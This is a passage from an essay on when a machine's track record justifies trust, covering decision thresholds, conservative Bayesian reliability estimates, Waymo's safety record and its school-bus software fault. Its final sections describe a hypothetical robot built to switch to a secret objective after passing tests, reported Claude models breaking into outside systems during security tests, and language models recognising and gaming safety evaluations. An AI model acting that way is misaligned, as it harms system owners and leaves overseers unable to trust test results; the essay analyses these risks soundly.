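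Understanding a system is most useful for predicting where it will stop performing well. One program learned to tell wolves from huskies partly by looking for snow in the background. It could score well on any set of photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow, but someone who knew about the snow would know not to trust it to identify a husky in snow. Jacovi and colleagues show that understanding can even make a poor system useful. Suppose a credit-scoring model is right half the time, but an explanation reveals that it is right for 90 per cent of one group of applicants and 10 per cent of another group of the same size. A loan officer can now rely on it for the first group.

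Jacovi and colleagues also propose a test of whether trust is *warranted*, meaning that the system's trustworthiness causes it. A user's trust is warranted if changing the system's trustworthiness would change her trust. Suppose she trusts a program because it has a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so her trust may often be correct. But if engineers secretly made the predictions worse and left the interface alone, she would trust the program as much as before. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model always performs well. Researchers can run the test by measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again.

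The test shows what is wrong with trusting a pleasant voice, and it doesn't require people to state their reasons. If a driver's habit of following a map would fade after a few wrong turns, the driver's trust is warranted, even if it is only implicit. But the test sets few requirements for how quickly or how much trust must change. A passenger who relies on last year's accident figures would eventually trust the taxi less if its driving got worse, but perhaps not until next year's figures came out, and her trust might fall by far too little. She can therefore pass the test without trusting the taxi to the right degree.

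Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations can provide the understanding that intrinsic trust requires. To explain an opaque program, engineers often build a second program that displays the relevant variables as a heatmap or a decision tree. The user then has to trust that the second program, which may be just as opaque, describes the first correctly. This is a good argument against accepting explanations untested, but engineers can test them. If a heatmap indicates that the program relies on snow, they can remove the snow and see whether the answer changes. Durán and Jongsma themselves count transparency as one indicator of reliability, though not a sufficient one.

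*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes two hypothetical models that both predict a phenomenon without error and come with accurate explanations of their own workings. Only one shares the phenomenon's real structure, and neither the predictions nor the explanations reveal which. This matters to a scientist who wants to learn how the world works, but not to a nurse who needs the right dose, as long as the predictions stay correct.

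Devitt gives understanding a larger role. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move so unexpected that its opponent, the champion Lee Sedol, left the table, but the move turned out to be very strong. Devitt imagines a similar program commanding a platoon and sending soldiers somewhere that makes no sense to them and seems to put lives at needless risk. She thinks the soldiers shouldn't trust it, even if it is more competent than a human commander. This is unconvincing as an argument about accuracy, because a strong record would be some evidence that the order was sound. The better argument is that soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, and they can't carry out that duty if they don't know what an order is for.

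### The makers' integrity

Devitt borrows a two-part model of trust from management research. *Competence* consists of skills, reliability and experience, and *integrity* consists of motives, honesty and character. She writes the model as T = f(C, I), meaning that trust depends on both, but she doesn't specify how. How they combine matters because if the two simply added up, enough honesty could make up for incompetence, which few patients would accept in a surgeon.

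A reviewer criticised the model for confusing influences with indicators, arguing that skills and experience produce competence, while reliability is a sign of it. Devitt replied with the example of a skilled carpenter who has years of experience but starts drinking after a divorce and becomes unreliable. This shows that reliability can vary while skill and experience stay the same, so it deserves separate attention. It doesn't show that reliability is a component of competence rather than a result of it, and on that point the reviewer seems to be right. The difficulty is greater with machines, because it is hard to say what skill a pepper-picking robot has beyond its ability to pick peppers reliably.

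Integrity fits machines even less well, so Devitt leans towards assigning it to the people behind them. She suggests it might be enough for these people to report the technical facts honestly to other experts, such as regulators. Their honesty is then a reason to believe the evidence about the machine. Developers decide which tests to run and which results to publish, so a 99 per cent success rate is much weaker evidence from a company that hides its failures than from one that reports them. Devitt also cites research showing that people generalise from integrity more widely than from competence. This seems reasonable here, since if a firm concealed a fault in its lorries, we have a reason to doubt its figures for taxis.

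The makers' good character can't replace those figures. Nothing suggests that the engineers behind Ariane 5 were dishonest, but the rocket still failed because its software couldn't fit a number into the space allotted for it. A user who knows only that the makers mean well has reason to expect them to be open about the faults they have found, but little reason to think they have found them all.

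### How much reason is enough

How confident a person needs to be depends on what she can gain or lose. Let *p* be the probability that the machine succeeds, *B* the gain if it does and *L* the loss if it fails, with both measured against what would happen if she didn't rely on it. Her expected result from relying on it is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

She should rely on the machine only if this is more than zero. Rearranging gives *p*(*B* + *L*) > *L*, and therefore

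*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

If a success gains the user as much as a failure loses, the machine must succeed more than half the time for the user to come out ahead on average. If a success gains 1 unit and a failure loses 99, the machine must succeed more than 99% of the time. At exactly 99%, the expected gain of 0.99 equals the expected loss of 0.01 × 99. A machine that succeeds 98% of the time fails only once in fifty attempts, but its user loses an average of one unit per attempt.

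Devitt gives similar figures as an illustration, suggesting that we may need to trust a brain surgeon to degree 0.99 but a checkout clerk only to 0.65, because the surgeon's decisions have a greater impact. In the formula, 0.99 means that the loss from failure is 99 times the gain from success, and 0.65 means that it is a little under twice the gain. But impact alone doesn't raise the threshold, since multiplying both *B* and *L* by a hundred leaves it unchanged. Devitt's figure for the surgeon suits an operation that the patient could safely do without. A patient who will soon die without an operation has much to gain and little to lose, and could sensibly accept a surgeon well below 0.99 if no better one is available.

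The same reasoning applies to her robot that drops one pepper in ten. If the gain from picking a pepper equals the loss from dropping one, the threshold is 0.5, and the robot's success rate of 0.9 is well above it. Suppose the same software lifts children from a boat while a human crew stands ready to do it safely. With *B* = 1 and *L* = 99, each attempt has an expected result of 0.9 − 9.9 = −9, so nobody should use it. But if the boat is sinking and no crew can reach it, a dropped child may be no worse off than one left on board. The loss from relying on the robot is then close to zero, and so is the threshold. The boat examples assume that the robot would drop children as rarely as it drops peppers, and its record with peppers is poor evidence for that.

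When failures differ in severity, *L* is the average loss per failure. The AI system that made one disastrous error in 1,000 cancer decisions had an average loss of 10.9, which gives a threshold of about 0.92. Its success rate of 0.99 was well above that, yet the oncologist was the better choice. Exceeding the threshold shows only that the machine is better than the alternative used to measure *B* and *L*, which in this case was making no decision.

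People can also look for more evidence before they decide. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two probability thresholds for doctors who suspect a disease. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further tests above the upper one, and test first in between. A company considering a new machine can similarly run a trial first, but the trial is worth running only if its result could change the decision.

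Deciding how much the gains and losses matter is partly a moral judgement. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups can accept the algorithm's estimate and claim to be putting safety first. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, argue more generally that reliability doesn't provide moral justification where the stakes are high. The formula illustrates one reason, because it adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. A taxi company may take most of the gain while pedestrians bear much of the loss.

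The formula also assumes that *p* is known, but in practice someone has to estimate it. A rescue robot that has lifted 99 out of 100 dummies has a success rate of 0.99 so far, but a robot with a true rate of 0.97 would do at least that well in about one in five sets of 100 lifts.

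## How a record of past performance supports confidence

Even if the rescue robot had lifted all 100 dummies, its true success rate could still be 0.97, since a robot with that rate completes 100 lifts without a drop about one time in twenty. A clean record therefore makes a high failure rate unlikely but does little to rule out a low one.

### What a clean record rules out

Let *q* be the probability that a machine fails on any one use. If *q* stays the same and the uses are independent of one another, the probability of *n* uses in a row without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty event, set this expression equal to 0.05 and solve for *q*:

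(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*q* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *q*) is very close to −*q* when *q* is small. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure probability. The bound is 3% after 100 uses without failure and 0.3% after 1,000, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as much testing.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths. American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Counting each mile as one use, the number of death-free miles needed to put the 95% bound at the human rate is

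*n* ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million.

Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the cars would have to drive about 435 million miles in total to show the same thing.

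Even then, the record would only show that the cars are no worse than the average human driver. They would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating, at the same 95% confidence level, a death rate 20% below the human one. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the equivalent comparison would take only 161 million miles. A fleet can therefore build a convincing record on injuries long before it has one on deaths.

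Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the 95% means a clean record would have at most a 5% chance of occurring if the true rate were above the bound. It doesn't mean that the cars have a 95% probability of being as safe as people. To get that kind of probability, an assessor needs a prior, which is the probability she gives to a claim before she counts the evidence in question.

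### The chance that the run continues

A passenger is usually less interested in *q* than in whether the next rides will go well. Bayesian statistics, which uses evidence to update a prior, can answer her directly. The simplest prior treats every value of *q* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Averaged over all those values, (1 − *q*)ⁿ comes to 1/(*n* + 1), which is the chance, before any testing, that the machine will succeed *n* times in a row. Its chance of succeeding *n* + *m* times in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of *m* more successes after *n* successes:

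(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

If an assessor starts with a uniform prior over a machine's success rate and sees 1,000 successes without a failure, the chance that the next use will succeed is 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%. But the chance that the next 1,000 uses will all succeed is 1,001/2,001, barely more than one half. The chance of doubling a perfect record stays close to one half however long the record gets. To be 95% sure of the next 1,000 uses, the assessor would need about 19,000 successes.

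Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, obtained the same result for software that runs continuously. If an assessor knows only that a program has run for a given time without failing, she should give it a 50:50 chance of running for that long again. Civil aviation requires its most critical systems to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The assessor would have to see a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years on a single machine, to give a system even odds of lasting a billion more. The requirement isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years.

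Fixing faults as they appear makes a system more reliable, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give test data for a command and control system whose engineers corrected faults as failures revealed them. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, while the total running time grew almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so those that remain tend to cause failures only rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

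The uniform prior can be criticised because it implies an even chance that the machine fails more than half the time, which nobody would believe of a car about to go on public roads. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to values of *q* near 0 and 1. It raises the chance of doubling a long record from 0.50 to about 0.71, which is still far too low for a safety-critical machine. Littlewood and Strigini argue that such changes to the prior can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude, and that an assessor who wants very high confidence at the end must have strong and well-founded beliefs at the start.

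### What reasons held before use can add

Suppose that an assessor has some reason to think that the machine contains no fault of the relevant kind. Perhaps its emergency braking system is simple, and engineers have checked it exhaustively. Let *t* be the prior probability that she gives to this. A machine without the fault succeeds every time. If she keeps the uniform prior for the remaining probability, 1 − *t*, the chance of *m* more successes after *n* successes becomes

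[*t* + (1 − *t*)/(*n* + *m* + 1)] / [*t* + (1 − *t*)/(*n* + 1)].

With *n* = *m* = 1,000 and *t* = 0.1, this is about 0.996. Allowing a one-in-ten chance that the machine is fault-free has raised the probability that it survives another 1,000 uses from about one half to 0.996. A fault-free machine is sure to survive the first 1,000 uses, while a faulty one, under the uniform prior, has only a 1 in 1,001 chance. The clean record therefore multiplies the odds in favour of a fault-free machine by 1,001, from 1:9 to about 111:1. If an assessor used the uniform prior alone, the record could not make a fault-free machine more probable, because that prior gives zero probability to *q* being exactly zero.

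This result is too good to accept as it stands. It depends on the assumption that a faulty machine probably fails often, in which case 1,000 clean uses almost rule it out. But engineers will already have removed most of the faults that cause frequent failures. Suppose instead that any remaining fault would cause a failure about once in 700 uses. A faulty machine would then have a 24% chance of surviving the first 1,000 uses and the same chance of surviving the next 1,000. The chance of doubling the record falls to

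(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.24²) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.24) ≈ 0.48,

which is slightly worse than the result for the assessor who had no special reason at all.

Conservative Bayesian inference guards against a flattering prior of this sort. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced the idea in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The assessor states only what she is willing to defend, such as the value of *t*, and then adopts the prior that fits this statement and gives the lowest confidence. The lowest chance of doubling a record is 2√*t*/(1 + √*t*), whatever the length of the record. The table compares this worst case with the uniform assumption for a machine that has 1,000 successes and needs 1,000 more.

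| Prior probability of no relevant fault | Chance of 1,000 more successes, uniform prior for the rest | Chance of 1,000 more successes, least favourable prior for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.955 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.9995 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0.97 |

Reasons held before use help in both columns, but weak ones help much less in the last column. To be 95% sure that a system will double its record under the least favourable prior, the assessor must start with *t* at about 0.82.

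### Conservative figures for road deaths

Hardly anyone would claim that a driverless car is free of relevant faults, so Zhao and colleagues start from a weaker claim. The assessor states how confident she is that the car has met its developers' goal, which in the paper's example is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. Under the least favourable prior that fits her claim, the car either just meets the goal or is very slightly more dangerous than the average human driver.

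If she starts 90% confident, her odds are 9:1. To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, she needs odds of 19:1, so the record has to multiply her odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Each death-free mile multiplies them by roughly 1 + 1.08 × 10⁻⁸, and therefore

*n* ≈ ln(2.1) / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles.

If she starts only 10% confident, the record has to multiply her odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million lies between these figures and almost matches the 273 million that the same calculation gives for someone who starts at 50%.

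The method protects an assessor from hidden assumptions, but not from overconfidence in the number she asserts. If she starts 95% sure that the car has met the goal, she needs no miles of driving at all. Such confidence can be badly misplaced. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) point out that the early Space Shuttle software, despite expensive verification, had a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), they cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as further examples. The prior confidence therefore needs evidence of its own. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest taking some of that evidence from how similar systems turned out.

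A prior can also be too modest. If the assessor claims only that the car may be 100 times safer than a human driver, no amount of clean driving will support the claim that it is 1,000 times safer.

All these formulas assume that uses are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, note that a sudden change in driving conditions could cause a car to make several mistakes in a row. A long clean run is then less reassuring, because the car may not have met the conditions in which it fails repeatedly. They found scenarios in which a perfect record supports less confidence than a record with some failures, because a few isolated failures may be evidence that failures don't come in clusters.

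### Frequentist and Bayesian trust

In *Prior to Trust* (2024), the philosophers Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero propose that these two schools of statistics correspond to two kinds of trust. A person has frequentist trust in a system if she has evidence that it behaves as she expects, such as a success rate in tests that is acceptably close to the rate she expected. She has Bayesian trust if she has such evidence and the system's output is also compatible with what she already believes.

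In one imagined case, a program that has passed its tests for recognising wolves labels a picture of a husky "wolf". Someone who knows little about dogs accepts the label. A dog trainer rejects it. She agrees that the program is trustworthy on the whole, but knows it will sometimes be wrong. Both people have frequentist trust in the program, but only the first has Bayesian trust in this output.

The example shows why two people with the same test results can reasonably act differently. However, the definition of Bayesian trust always includes frequentist trust, so background beliefs can only reduce trust, whereas in Bayesian reasoning a prior can also increase it. In the calculations for road deaths, good prior reasons reduced the necessary mileage from 275 million to 69 million, and poor ones raised it to 476 million. Compatibility is also a cruder test than Bayes' theorem, which allows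 that a trainer unsure about a blurred photograph might sensibly let an excellent program change her mind.

The frequentist approach is useful in practice because people who disagree about the machine beforehand can still agree on the bound of 3/*n*, but it leaves out everything the engineers know. Decision-makers usually have to take that knowledge into account somehow, so it seems better to state it as a prior that others can challenge.

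### Deploying a few machines at a time

If a clean record supports only limited claims about the future, one response is to claim no more than it supports. In what engineers call bootstrapping, an operator can put a few machines into service, watch them, and use their record to justify adding more.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) explains the reasoning behind certifying aircraft software. Regulators expect no catastrophic failure in the life of all aircraft of one type, which could mean 100 million to a billion flights, but there might be only 1,000 test flights before certification. If checks on the software justify 99% confidence that it has no relevant fault, the chance of a failure-free lifetime is at least 99%, however many flights that involves. But regulators also want some protection in case the software does have a fault,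 and 1,000 test flights provide little protection over a billion flights.

Rushby and colleagues argue that when a new aircraft type enters service, regulators need enough confidence for perhaps the first six months, when few are flying, rather than for its whole lifetime. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet. They propose this as an explanation of existing practice and suggest experiments to test whether the calculations support it and whether certifiers find it plausible.

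Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini used conservative Bayesian inference to work out how fast a fleet can grow. Their "confidence horizon" is the amount of future operation for which the chance of no accident stays above a chosen level. If the prior probability that there is no relevant fault is 0.92 and the required confidence is 95%, the horizon is about five times the accident-free operation so far. A fleet of constant size that has run for two months without an accident can therefore run for about ten more months.

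A growing fleet shortens the horizon in calendar time. When vehicles join at a steady rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of the time, so the horizon is √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times the period already completed. In one hypothetical case, five vehicles run for two years in a closed site such as a mine, and the operator then adds ten a month. The horizon immediately drops to about ten months. If the operator adds only three a month for the first year of expansion, the horizon never falls below about fifteen months.

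Deploying vehicles in stages doesn't change how many miles, on average, a hidden fault takes to cause its first accident. But with fewer vehicles on the road, the operator has more time to notice that accident and stop the fleet before another one. People who share the road with the first vehicles bear part of the risk, so the reasons for trusting those vehicles beforehand must be good enough to justify even a small start.

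Bishop and colleagues' formulas apply only while there are no accidents, since a single accident caused by the self-driving function disproves the claim that it is fault-free. They think a total loss of confidence is reasonable if the accident comes very early. But in a large fleet, even acceptably safe vehicles will eventually have accidents. A car whose true rate is one serious accident per 100 million kilometres has roughly a 10% chance of having one in its first 10 million, and about an even chance by 70 million. An accident at that stage may be bad luck or a sign of a bad car, and their method gives no way to tell which. After many accidents, ordinary statistics can show which, as long as updates to the vehicles or changes in their use haven't altered the rate.

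### The record of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have now reached that stage for injuries. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet of 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco through June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries (841 fewer) and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had.

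The comparison is between the taxis' crashes per mile driven without a human driver and Waymo's benchmarks for people driving on surface streets. It counts every crash involving one of the taxis, regardless of fault. Waymo (2026) described the benchmark for its previous update, which covered 220 million miles to March 2026, as human drivers in the same areas over the same period.

Percentages alone don't show how much evidence there is. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the differences as numbers for the March update, so readers can work out the approximate crash counts.

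| Type of crash, to March 2026 | Fewer than benchmark | Reduction | Implied Waymo crashes | Implied benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 45 | 94% | 3 | 48 |
| Airbag deployed | 306 | 82% | 67 | 373 |
| Any reported injury | 707 | 82% | 155 | 862 |

The figure for the most serious crashes is based on about three events. A fleet that truly averaged almost nine such crashes could plausibly have had only three, but even nine would be about 80% below the benchmark. If the benchmark is sound, chance can't explain the difference.

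The benchmark is harder to assess, and Waymo calculates the comparison itself. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, calls the results promising but advises caution about the method. Quartz (2026) described the human drivers as travelling identical routes, but Waymo claims only the "same areas", where two drivers may use different streets at different hours. Quartz also reports analysts' warning that the taxis drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The federal rules for reporting crashes changed in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025), so counts from before and after may not be exactly comparable.

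An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers. The study's independence matters more than the exact percentage, which isn't directly comparable with Waymo's figures for injuries. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The results also varied by place, as the title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) indicates. A passenger in Austin should therefore give more weight to local figures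 than to the average, although the local figures are based on fewer miles.

The record is still short for judging deaths alone. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even without a single death, a record of that length would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed. Waymo's headline comparison also groups deaths with serious injuries. The fleet now drives more than four million miles a week. At that pace, it would take more than fifty years to complete the 11 billion miles needed to demonstrate a death rate 20% below the human one, though a much larger advantage would take less time to demonstrate.

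## When a good record misleads

Waymo's 271 million miles are evidence about next week's rides only if next week's rides resemble the earlier ones. Every inference from a track record depends on this assumption. The formula (1 − *q*)ⁿ, for example, holds only if *q* stays the same from one use to the next. Hume pointed out that experience can't prove the assumption. Anyone who argues that the future will resemble the past because it always has is already assuming that it will.

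Everyone has to make the assumption, but people can ask what it requires in a particular case. A machine's record supports a prediction if the conditions of use stay much the same, the machine stays the same, the record is accurate and complete, and the machine behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Any of these can be false while the record still looks excellent.

### Changed conditions

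Devitt imagines a system that works well for native English speakers but breaks down where people mix languages. Its success rate was an average over the conditions in which it was measured, and most of those were easy.

Suppose a driverless taxi meets a stopped school bus on one trip in 10,000 and handles it wrongly one time in five. It makes this mistake on 1/10,000 × 1/5 of its trips, or once in 50,000. The operator then moves the taxi to the streets around a school, where it meets a stopped bus on one trip in 20. It now makes the mistake on 1/20 × 1/5 of its trips, or once in 100, which is 500 times as often, even though the taxi drives the same way as before.

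An assessor who knows that conditions have changed could discard the old record or go on using all of it. Engineers often do one or the other, according to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, who propose a compromise. In their example, a car has driven in a city through the winter and is about to drive there in summer with the same software. They count driving in scenarios, which are short sequences of events on the road. The assessor wants to be confident that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. Before counting any driving, she makes three claims:

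- She is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one winter scenario in 10,000.
- She is 80% confident of the same thing for summer.
- She is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter.

She supports the third claim with data on weather and traffic. In the example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving.

The method then uses conservative Bayesian inference to find the lowest confidence compatible with her claims. In the paper, this is 0.844 with 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record. Another 1,000 clean winter scenarios raise it to 0.899, about the same increase as 120 summer ones would give. The benefit of extra winter driving levels off because it can't show whether summer is as safe as winter.

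The exact figures look too generous. With no winter record, the three claims allow a prior that gives 80% probability to a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and 20% to a rate just above 1 in 1,000. After 200 clean summer scenarios, the confidence is then

(0.8 × 0.9999²⁰⁰) / (0.8 × 0.9999²⁰⁰ + 0.2 × 0.999²⁰⁰) ≈ 0.83,

which is below the paper's worst case of 0.844. The method is still useful because it makes the assessor state how much she thinks the old conditions resemble the new ones, so that other people can dispute it.

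Her answer can cover only the differences she thought to compare. Statistics on rain and darkness might suggest that September is an easy month for driving, but they don't account for American children going back to school that month.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around the front of the bus and along its side, passing close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month. Its notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), also records that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles of driving that July.

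The investigation didn't contradict Waymo's good injury figures. Waymo reported no collisions from this behaviour, so it could have gone on for months without affecting those figures. The cars may even have treated school buses better than human drivers do, since people often pass the buses illegally too. But the cars shared their software, so a fault in one could recur in any of them in the same situation. A parent at a bus stop had good reason to care more about that situation than about an average across several cities.

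The Austin school district documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it had. Waymo had already updated its software by then, but the district's request still made sense, because it would have kept the cars out of the conditions in which they had failed until someone had shown that the update worked.

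Waymo has used similar restrictions for other faults. In 2026 it recalled software that might let cars drive into standing water on faster roads, and NHTSA lists tighter weather limits as the interim remedy. When Waymo found that cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways, it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix, according to NHTSA's notice of that recall. Such restrictions make future uses resemble the successful part of the record again, but they also limit what the cars can do.

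### Changed software

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the school-bus fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. The cars had an older feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. Neither the older feature nor the new predictions had caused this alone.

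The 100 million miles Waymo had completed by July therefore came from software that didn't have the problem. Waymo deployed the August release widely in mid-September and started to replace it on 5 November. At about two million miles a week, the faulty version had driven roughly 14 million miles by then, and only a small part of those can have involved school buses.

NHTSA made a similar mistake in the other direction when it judged that earlier incidents like the one in Atlanta were highly likely, partly because the cars had driven so many miles. Waymo dates the first known event from this fault to 22 September, the day of the Atlanta incident. If that is right, most of the miles NHTSA relied on were irrelevant to the fault.

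Engineers often assess an update by asking whether the new version is no worse than the old one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find versions of this principle in transport safety, American medical regulation and the standards for car electronics, but say that none of these specify how much weight to give the belief that the new version is no worse. Their own method assumes that the software doesn't change, and they leave updates to future work. Updates are probably harder to handle than seasons, because an assessor can look up how often it rains in June but not how a change to one part of a program will affect the others. A new version can also be better on average and still fail in a situation that the old one handled well.

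Waymo had installed a correction in all the affected cars by 17 November 2025, but the incidents continued. On 12 January 2026, one of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin and prompted a remote human assistant to say whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers passed the same bus, according to a preliminary account from the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). Remote assistants are part of the system too, so a change in their training or workload can make an old record less relevant, even if the software stays the same.

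NHTSA opened another inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the correction was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was complete.

### Gaps in the record

Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices and reports it and the authorities act. The event that Waymo identified as the first from the August release led to no citation, and the company found it by monitoring its own cars.

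Even an organisation that searches its own records can miss failures. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model might have had internet access, but missed a further set that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of about 481 million transcripts, that found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The second search is much better evidence that the list is complete, but the first could have seemed thorough to anyone who didn't know what it had left out.

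A complete list of failures can still lack important details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that checks a car's planned movements and decides whether to intervene. The monitor can raise a false alarm by intervening when the plan was safe, or miss a danger by allowing an unsafe plan. In the paper's sample log, it makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses.

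A cruder log would record only four failures in 50,000 decisions, or 0.008%. Suppose that just 100 of those decisions involved real danger. If two of the four failures were missed dangers, the monitor failed in 2% of dangerous situations. But the cruder log doesn't separate misses from other failures, so an assessor couldn't tell whether the monitor had missed none of the dangers or 4% of them.

Salako and Muhammad find that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to be conservative. A cautious assumption might not be cautious enough. If the assessor counts all four failures as misses, she is pessimistic about misses but also assumes that the monitor never raises a false alarm, and a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash too.

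Classifying the failures isn't always simple either. If the monitor makes the car brake and nothing bad happens, that doesn't prove braking was necessary. Engineers have to work out what would have happened otherwise, using data from before the car braked and a model of how other road users would have reacted, so the record of failures depends partly on whether that model is right.

### The robot that changes on a set date

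The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that the same observations can support conflicting predictions. In Devitt's version, a thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The first emerald examined after the date will be green if "all emeralds are green" is true, but blue if "all emeralds are grue" is true.

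Devitt imagines malevolent programmers who build a robot like this. It passes hundreds of real tests and thousands of simulated ones, and people come to depend on it. Then, in a year the programmers chose (2025 in Devitt's example), it switches to a secret objective.

Bayes' theorem shows why more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. Before the switch, an honest robot and a treacherous one would both pass every test. The results are equally probable under either hypothesis, so they don't change the odds between the two. If an assessor gave the treacherous robot a probability of one in a million before testing, she should still give it one in a million after ten thousand successes.

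For most machines, that probability is very low because few people have both the motive and the skill to build such a thing. Goodman answered his puzzle by preferring terms such as "green", which people have long used in successful predictions. This is a good reason to expect green emeralds, but it gives less reassurance about robots, because someone might want a robot to change sides, while nobody has a motive to make emeralds change colour.

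### Systems that recognise tests

A system may respond to signs that it is being tested, and so behave differently afterwards, even without a treacherous programmer or a preset date. Several reports from 2026 suggest that language models increasingly recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases, the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the same tendency rose in Chinese models from almost nothing to near the American level within months.

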